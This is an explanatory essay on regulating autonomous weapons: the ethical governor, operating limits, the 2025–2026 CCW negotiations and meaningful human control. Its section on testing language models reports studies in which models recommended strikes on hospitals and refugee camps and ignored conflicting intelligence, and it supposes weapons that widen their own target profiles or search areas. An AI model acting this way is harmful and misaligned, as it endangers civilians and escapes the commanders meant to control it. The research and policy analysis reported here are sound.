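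The strength of this argument depends on which humans the robot would replace. A nervous young soldier at a checkpoint may well do worse than a machine that can wait because it has no life to protect. But the crew of a remotely piloted drone is in no danger either, and may have time to consult a lawyer. Fear also doesn't explain the crimes that commanders order. A governor could help prevent those, because its permanent prohibitions would apply to commanders too. It would work only if its programmers had listed the crime and nobody with access had changed the list.

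### Objections and replies

The governor applies its rules to statements such as "target discriminated", and Arkin's team assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately enough to supply these statements. Under the published procedure, if the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats it as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. The procedure includes no method for finding out whether someone has surrendered. The sensors must still recognise a white flag or a soldier crawling for help before the governor can apply the rule.

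Another objection is that much of the law consists of open-ended standards. A machine can apply the rule "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour", but what "drive with reasonable care" requires depends on the case. "Excessive" and "feasible" are also open-ended standards. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin replied that the logic need not be deep, because the rules are explicit in many cases.

Many prohibitions can be written down as rules, including those on attacking hospitals and using banned weapons, but translating them into code can change them. The law of war forbids attacks on cultural property. The prototype's version forbade attacks on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark, which protects more than the law does. It also had no exception for soldiers who fire from behind a cemetery wall.

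The objection about values concerns the governor's damage table, which allows no collateral damage at the lowest level of military necessity and even "high" damage at the highest. The entries were hypothetical, but any real table would need entries too. Critics argue that civilian lives and military advantage are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for weighing them, so whoever fills in the table is inventing a scale.

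Supporters of encoding this judgement can answer that commanders make the same trade-off whenever they approve a strike, and that a table at least lets lawyers examine the trade-off beforehand. American forces have used a threshold of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. But that threshold determines who decides, and a strike below it may still be unlawful.

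*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, rejects this framing. It argues that talk of thresholds and "acceptable risk" can obscure what is being decided, and it regards the targeting of people by machines as a moral line. Better engineering cannot answer this objection, because it would stand even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Someone who shares Arkin's view would reply that the civilians a more accurate machine would have saved also have a moral claim.

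Finally, a list of rules covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose a militia starts moving its wounded in ice-cream vans. A soldier who notices the stretchers can work out what to do, but a governor with no rule about stretchers cannot take them into account. The best reply is to make holding fire the default and let the weapon attack only when every condition on a strict list is met. A weapon that fires only in clear cases does not need to answer every legal question.

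That argument is convincing for some weapons, such as one that attacks warships far from any shipping lane. But many lawful targets will escape, and an enemy who learns the conditions will make sure never to meet all of them.

### Testing language models on the law of war

Large language models offer a different approach. They have learned the law as text, so they can respond to a word like "excessive" even if no programmer has defined it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how well they do this.

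The simplest test is to ask a model for something illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 requests that violated the ICRC's list of 161 customary rules, such as asking how to disguise fighters as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each request was a single, openly unlawful message. The models did less well when a request used technical language or asked for computer code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the results encouraging but fragile, since nothing guarantees that models will keep refusing in longer exchanges or when they act with more autonomy.

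In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models' knowledge of the rules. They used language models to turn passages from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with 95.4 per cent. The weakest model scored 81.1 per cent, and guessing among the three options would have given about 33. The test counted a refusal as a failure, whereas Mavi and colleagues counted it as a success, so a model that refused to discuss violence would do badly on this test and well on theirs.

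One of the questions describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rule that the attack may proceed if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A commander would need to know whether 15 casualties are excessive in this case, but a model can get full marks without answering that question.

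Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing a real decision. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Legal compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. The models usually went wrong because they failed to identify that a legal constraint applied. Reasoning step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it.

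Li and colleagues also degraded the intelligence that the models received. When 60 per cent of the information was missing, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52. When contradictory reports replaced 40 per cent of the information, it fell to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict. These scores measure tactics and do not show how far legal compliance fell, but a commander who ignored a conflicting report could easily breach the duty to verify the target.

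The same study contains some evidence that lawyers can write legal judgement down. Language models also served as judges, and their verdicts on 27 sample scenarios were compared with those of human experts. The models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time when they used checklists written by military lawyers, and 71.1 per cent when they relied on their own legal judgement. So a machine can apply a good checklist for proportionality fairly consistently. But legal experts had annotated every scenario beforehand, and nobody will have done that for a bus that appears on the road during an attack.

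*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air conflict lasting 14 turns, with a single model playing all six countries in each simulation. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one of these five strikes in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Among strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, the average estimate of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

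GPT-4o refused 98.8 per cent of the unlawful requests from Mavi and colleagues and was joint first in the test by Johns and colleagues. These results are compatible with its record in the simulations, where it chose an average of 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation. Six countries with three actions a turn could make 252 choices in 14 turns, so civilian strikes were about 0.6 per cent of choices if the countries used all their moves. A model with a very low error rate in a test can still attack civilians in every third campaign.

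Newer models have since surpassed all of these and may well score better. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model would behave in the field, because the researchers supplied the facts in writing. In the field, a system has to work out from sensor data whether the bus contains soldiers, while the enemy tries to mislead it, and knowing the law does not help if it gets that wrong. The tests are more useful for rejecting models, since one that recommends bombing a hospital when given the facts is unlikely to do better with a blurred image.

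The simulations may also have made the models look worse than they are. Drinkall acknowledges that half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there was no human baseline. The results can't show whether Arkin was right about how machines compare with soldiers without data on how often staff officers given the same menu would have chosen to strike the hospital.

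## Which limits can be fixed before a weapon is used?

A weapon needs less legal judgement if the people who launch it control which situations it can encounter. For example, a torpedo that attacks only submarines, in deep water that no civilian submarine visits, does not need to distinguish military submarines from civilian ones. Its crew judge the range of situations it could encounter in advance, and launch it only if an attack would be lawful in practically all of them. They define that range by setting operating limits, which are the target types, area, duration and number of engagements allowed without further permission.

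These limits matter because a person may make no further decisions after launch. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Wider limits leave that person less certain of the target, time and place.

### What each limit prevents

A limit on target types keeps the weapon from attacking objects whose status depends on circumstances. Listing two specific models of radar vehicle is much better than listing "military vehicles", which would include any lorry an army has borrowed. This limit does not prevent the weapon from attacking a real radar in a place where an attack would be unacceptable.

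Limiting the area lets staff study the ground beforehand and gives the weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has one civilian vehicle resembling the target for every four square kilometres, and that the software misidentifies 2 per cent of them. The expected number of mistakes in a full search is 0.25 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.5 over 100 square kilometres, but only 0.1 over 20. Cutting the area to a fifth therefore reduces expected mistakes as much as cutting the software's error rate to a fifth, and the area limit is far easier to check.

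How long a weapon operates matters because information about the target area goes out of date. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in ten minutes and 3.3 kilometres in forty. If staff have confirmed that nobody is within a kilometre of the targets, a ten-minute limit protects pedestrians but a forty-minute limit does not. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 7 kilometres in ten minutes, so near a busy road, a time limit short enough to protect people in cars might leave the weapon no time to search.

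A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. Twenty munitions with the same software will tend to make the same mistake. If staff must stop after two strikes and look at the pictures, they may find the fault before the other eighteen munitions repeat it. The pause also lets them add up the harm so far, which no single munition can do.

The four limits work only if the software cannot change them. A system that learns during a mission might broaden its own target profile, and one that plans its own search might extend the area to follow a vehicle that drove out of it. A draft international text of December 2025 would have barred systems from "significantly" modifying their mission parameters without human intervention. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, some participants at a consultation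 the next month objected to the word "significantly". Their objection was reasonable, because ten successive extensions of 5 per cent, none significant on its own, would enlarge an area by 63 per cent. A stricter design locks the limits at launch and lets the weapon choose only its route within them.

Timely deactivation covers whatever the other limits missed. The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link could comply by blowing itself up when its fuel ran out, even though nobody could have stopped an attack before then.

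The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time frame and area, for instance because it has lost track of its position. The rule gives no protection when an enemy feeds the weapon a false position inside the permitted area, because that position does not trigger the rule.

Even perfect limits may not satisfy the law by themselves. Sari (2026), a working paper from the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the individual target. Sari argues that people cannot fully meet this duty when they activate the weapon, because the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon attacks. Limits reduce what is left to verify, but an onboard system or a person monitoring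 the weapon must still verify the rest.

### A sample specification

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an army has one with a receiver for radar signals, a camera and a radio link that carries short commands but no video. The army wants to destroy air-defence radars in farmland that most residents have left. Its specification might read as follows:

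| Limit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target type | Two named models of vehicle-mounted air-defence radar; the receiver and the camera must both identify the same model |
| Area | A rectangle of 8 by 5 kilometres, every part of it at least 1 kilometre from an inhabited building |
| Duration | 40 minutes after the munition enters the area |
| Engagements | One; staff launch no second munition until an officer has reviewed the data from the first |
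| Mission parameters | Staff lock them at launch; the munition chooses only its route and height |
| Deactivation | The operator can abort the attack until 3 seconds before impact |
| Doubt about time or place | If its position may be wrong by more than 200 metres, or the 40 minutes run out, the munition breaks off and requests instructions; after a minute without a reply, it lands in a chosen empty field and disarms itself |

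Twelve minutes into the search, the enemy jams satellite navigation. The munition falls back on its motion sensors, whose error grows by 25 metres a minute. After eight minutes the error reaches 200 metres, so the munition breaks off, receives no reply and disarms itself in the field. It has behaved as specified, but the army has lost a munition and the enemy has learned that jamming protects its radars.

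On another day, meteorologists park a weather-radar van inside the rectangle. The receiver wrongly identifies its signal as coming from one of the two military models, but the camera shows a white van with a dome on the roof, so the munition keeps circling. The specification works here too, because one entry requires both sensors to agree, whereas a munition that relied on its receiver alone would have killed the meteorologists.

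The specification fails in the next case. Half an hour into the search, the munition finds a genuine military radar. Several families fleeing on tractors from a town 10 kilometres away have stopped beside it to rest since the launch. The radar is on the target list, the area and time are within the set limits, and both sensors agree, so the munition dives. The operator could still call off the attack but has no video and does not know the families are there.

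Whether anyone broke the law depends on what the staff could reasonably have expected. They should have foreseen the danger if families had been using that road all week, but they may have broken no rule if nobody had passed for a month. Either way, the specification permitted an attack that a competent commander who saw the tractors would probably have stopped.

Staff could restrict the munition in three ways, each of which would leave more radars standing. They could cut the search to ten minutes, in which a tractor at 20 kilometres an hour covers 3.3 kilometres instead of 13. They could require the munition to hold fire and send a picture whenever its camera detects people or other vehicles within 100 metres of the target. That would need a better link and software that reliably detects people lying under trees, and it would reward an enemy who illegally parked radars among civilians.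 Or they could use the munition only where there are no roads.

### The draft of December 2025 and the text of September 2026

States have spent three years trying to agree on such limits in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which met in Geneva for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains nearly every limit in the sample specification. It would have states restrict target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements, and keep each weapon within a defined perimeter, but it gives no figures for any of these limits.

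On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report includes a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible instrument.

The December draft characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair stated for the record, hours before the adoption, that the final version should be read as covering what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Under this reading, a system that decides which members of a class of targets to attack meets the definition even if people chose the class. The Chair distinguished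 this from a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation.

By this reading, the sample munition is an autonomous weapon because nobody chose the individual radar. The swarm that hunts a scattered tank formation is as hard to classify as under the Pentagon's directive, which uses almost the same phrase.

The draft's prohibitions mostly restate existing law. They forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, by nature cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. They also forbid any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL and affirms that compliance requires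 human control and judgement. It also reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a few days later, shows more of the losses. France listed the subjects it considered missing from the adopted text, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

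| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Adopted elements |
|---|---|---|
| Law that weapons must comply with | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply | States shall refrain | Absent |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Absent |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | No significant change without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
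| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended for significant modifications | Left for later work |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Absent |

The manufacturing clause was dropped on 3 September. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The clause also let states keep unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, a loophole that some participants in the January consultation objected to, Acheson reports. One wanted the paragraph removed because it borrowed from the treaty on cluster munitions but left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations.

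References to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were missing from the December draft, returned in the July 2026 version, and were removed again before adoption.

The limit on changing mission parameters seems to have remained until shortly before the text was adopted. On the day of the adoption, Türkiye was still explaining that it understood the relevant paragraph to let a weapon perform autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised earlier. Navigation is harmless enough if the weapon stays inside its area, but "self-protection" could allow a drone to attack something for firing at it, even if that thing was not on its target list.

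The American delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as critical advances. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply these concepts. The Chair pointed to a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and to measures to reduce risk throughout its life. The December draft is more useful for writing a specification because it names the quantities to limit.

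### The Red Cross's two additions

In August 2026 the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two more rules. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Its wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

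The December draft had something close to the second rule, but it referred only to "military objects". A bus could arguably count as one while it is carrying soldiers, whereas the ICRC's wording would exclude the bus. The restriction was gone by July.

Besides the difficulty of recognising when people are surrendering or wounded, the ICRC fears that weapons designed to target people will also be used outside the battlefield. Police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups could also buy or modify them.

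The sample munition would satisfy both rules, since it looks for vehicles that are military by nature, but it would still kill the families on the tractors. The rule about people covers what triggers the weapon, not who is nearby, so it has to be combined with limits on area and time.

A government facing an invasion might object that the ICRC's rules would bar autonomous weapons from attacking much of the invading force, including infantry on foot and machine guns on civilian pickup trucks. Its soldiers could still attack them with weapons for which a person selects each target. But enemy jamming can cut the link those weapons need, which is one reason armies want autonomy. The rules would therefore hamper defenders most where jamming is heaviest, and supporters have to argue that the protection justifies this disadvantage.

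### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It argued that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that such weapons may reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. The United States has been just as reluctant to accept binding rules, though it presents the issue more as unfinished expert work. It asked for a multi-year mandate to clarify how existing rules apply, with subgroups for technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

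Their case is serious. Existing law forbids anyone to launch the sample munition over a road they know is full of refugees. New prohibitions could also rule out a weapon that is safer than the alternative. The munition did not strike the weather truck when its camera and receiver gave conflicting readings, but an artillery shell fired at the truck by mistake would have hit it.

Supporters of a treaty answer that a gunner at least knows where the shell is going. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC drew the same contrast in November between "unpredictable" autonomous weapons and a bullet with a predictable path. The law requires attackers to limit a weapon's effects but does not specify how long or how widely a weapon may search. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Anna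 Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make, so criminals and armed groups will get them too.

A treaty based on the adopted elements would settle less of this than either side suggests. Even the fuller December draft says that states "should" limit duration, so each army could still choose ten minutes or forty. The ICRC's additional rules on targeting people and civilian vehicles would change more, because an inspector or journalist who obtained a weapon's target list could check whether it included either without knowing anything about the state's planning. The argument for new law is therefore stronger for those two rules than for most of what the experts agreed on.

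Several governments hold positions between the two camps. India wants the talks to continue but opposes rushing to an instrument or stigmatising new technology. China says it favours binding rules "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers calculated ambiguity, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Türkiye joined the September consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

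Support for negotiations has nonetheless grown. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. The 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but its decisions require consensus.

### The October vote and the November mandate

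No state has a veto at the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution that calls for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons but does not oblige any state to negotiate. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

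The number of states in favour has hardly changed since December 2024, when the full Assembly adopted an earlier resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The two resolutions asked for different things, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the United States and Israel have since joined the states voting no.

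Three weeks after the October vote, the parties to the CCW met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened formal negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it do so. The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November.

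The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*, the conference's Swiss president said afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts are still supposed to produce an instrument, not just keep talking.

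The mandate does not settle whether that instrument will be legally binding. Anews reports that the experts will recommend its legal nature and may recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Voluntary guidelines also remain possible. The content is undecided too, and the conference's president said that the process should work out which weapons to forbid and which only to regulate. The ICRC's two additions and the provisions that dropped out in September could return. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028.

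Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to be ready to start a separate process outside the current UN framework, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions this way, each within about two years. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. South Africa, which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, has argued against leaving the CCW because it brings together states with different security interests and technological capabilities.

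## What does meaningful human control require?

Any instrument that the experts draft by 2028 will have to state what people must still do when a weapon selects its own targets. Governments on both sides of the treaty debate accept that people must keep some kind of control, but they disagree about who must exercise it, when, and over what. Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people effectively determine the use of force and answer for it. That definition is too vague to guide weapons design, so philosophers, lawyers and officials have tried to make it more precise.

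### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry considered this legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Somebody sets the parameters of even the most autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" without further detail does not rule out any weapon.

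Article 36 therefore set three requirements. People need information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a specific object has been suggested as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group Article 36 asked diplomats at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

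Others soon adopted the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noticed the change in 2014 and warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that users of the phrase might mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. These are very different demands, because an army can control a type of missile through testing, training and storage without controlling what any particular missile hits.

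### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted a definition of meaningful human control that would fit weapons already in uncontroversial use. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, they objected to a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. The committee wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly stopping the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that hardly anyone has met that standard since the invention of the catapult, though the comparison is imperfect because a catapult's crew at least chose where to aim.

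Horowitz and Scharre then looked at how people control existing weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and knows only what the sensors show. A bomber pilot who attacks a planned target relies on the lawyers and staff officers who chose it days earlier. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a separate human decision for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre considered all of these to be under meaningful control.

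The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases like that of a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. The person acts every time the weapon fires, but knows nothing about the target.

Their own account has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
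3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

Meaningful human control does not require one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot may rely on the planner who identified the building, and each is then responsible for their own part. The weapon does not have to be recallable after launch, provided that its operators understand how it will behave and where it is unreliable.

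### Tracking and tracing

The first two components concern what people know when they decide. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) also ask how the machine would behave if the facts were different. The two philosophers, at Delft University of Technology, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go into the street to help someone but be unable to, because the process does not respond to the reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

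Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and its designers as parts of one long decision process, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from the theory.

The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a system has to register whether children are at the target. It tracks this fact if two statements are true:

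- If children were there, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, it would not register any.

The system's behaviour must then change to match. A good record is not enough, because a system can be right for the wrong reason, like the software that learned to look for sand instead of missile launchers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no sensor is perfect and that somebody must set a threshold for how reliably a system has to respond, but they do not propose one.

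The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for the system. The condition fails if the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody is both able and motivated to prevent an accident.

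Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because the crash traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a commander can control an attack through decisions made before launch.

By this account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do something terrible. When a drone destroys a village's water truck on a commander's orders, it responds exactly to the commander's reasons and the commander understands what it will do, so the strike is under full human control even though it is a crime. The account also doesn't specify whether the relevant reasons are those of the operator, the general or the legislature, so two people who accept the definition may still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

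### Applying the accounts to three systems

Three hypothetical cases show the differences. In the first, a ship's captain switches a missile-defence gun to automatic mode because enemy missiles are approaching. In the second, the loitering munition described earlier, which sends no video, finds a radar with families on tractors resting beside it. In the third, a decision-support system sends a reviewer a list of buildings to strike, each with a photograph and a score, and the reviewer has a few seconds for each.

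| System | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Met, if switching it on starts one attack | Met | Met only if no friendly aircraft can come near | Met, if the captain knows what the gun may mistake for a missile |
| Loitering munition | Doubtful, because staff knew too little about the target area | Met, if staff had good reason to expect no civilians | Not met | Met |
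| Recommendation tool | Not met, because the reviewer does not know why each building is listed | Not met | Not met, if new facts about a building reach neither the tool nor the reviewer | Not met, if only the developers know the error rates |

Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept weapons like the ship's gun, because people set its rules of engagement, decide when to activate it and can switch it off. Under the tracking condition, it also matters whether the gun would fire at a friendly helicopter flying quickly towards the ship. If it would, it is not responding to the difference between friend and enemy, even if no helicopter ever takes that course. American Patriot air-defence batteries did shoot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003. A navy can meet the condition without changing the software, by keeping its own aircraft out of the gun's range. Santoni de Sio and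 van den Hoven give a similar example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists but has its own lane.

The accounts differ most on the munition. Its staff made a conscious decision based on the information they had, engineers tested it, and an officer who knew it could not detect bystanders signed for the launch. Yet the munition would attack while the families are there, even though the commander has an overriding reason not to. A defender could argue that the operating limits make such cases rare enough for the munition to count as sufficiently responsive, but nobody can settle this without a threshold. Horowitz and Scharre's test suits a court deciding whether the staff did anything wrong, while the tracking condition is more useful to an engineer because it identifies what the munition lacks.

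The recommendation tool is the only one of the three in which a human decides on every strike, yet it does worst on the tests. Horowitz and Scharre accept a pilot relying on a planner because the planner is another person who can answer for the choice, but the reviewer is relying on software, which can't be held responsible. If the same reviewer had twenty minutes for each building, along with the underlying intelligence and the tool's error rates, they might satisfy all the tests, although experiments on how readily people defer to machines give reason to doubt this. Article 36 treats a positive human action as necessary, but none of the accounts treats it as sufficient.

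### What the official phrases permit

The US has never adopted the term "meaningful human control". Its directive has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. Horowitz and Scharre list what the directive asks for to ensure such judgement, including safeties in hardware and software, realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, an interface that trained operators understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and time limits. But the directive does not set a fixed level of judgement. A commander may exercise judgement by choosing a type of target and an area, then launching a weapon that selects the individual target, so the phrase permits both the ship's gun and the loitering munition.

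Britain uses similar language. Its policy treats weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, which records campaigners' first reaction to the government's defence AI strategy. The campaigners welcomed the position but complained of a lack of detail.

UN diplomats have repeatedly reworded the requirement for human control. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the Chair had also moved it from the part of the draft that restates existing IHL to the part on obligations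 specific to autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the experts settled on "control and human judgement".

Delegates argued at length over the new word order. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because "human judgment and control" might suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel maintained that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its parameters and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls a military needs. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could imply that a machine could control itself. The campaign group Human Rights Watch shared this concern, and its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends attaching "human" to both words.

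A more practical dispute concerned what happens after activation. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal does not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. Norway also thought that a decision before activation would not always be enough, because the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change.

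Pakistan usefully distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who studies the ground diligently and then launches a munition that nobody can call back has shown care but lacks the capacity to respond if a bus arrives. That commander would still comply with a rule that required only care.

Neither the American phrase nor the UN's requires a person to approve every strike. Even the ICRC told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, partly by limiting targets, area and time. In another United Nations transcript, from the day of the adoption, Türkiye said that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

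The phrases differ in emphasis. The American one mentions only judgement and leaves the means of control to other parts of the directive. The UN's version makes control a requirement in its own right, but in a non-binding text. The wording reflects a disagreement that Horowitz and Scharre described in 2015. Some people treat human control as a way of complying with existing law, while others treat it as an additional principle, under which a weapon could obey every current rule and still be unlawful.

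### The argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known reason for such a principle in 2007. He assumed that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and asked who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be called a war crime.

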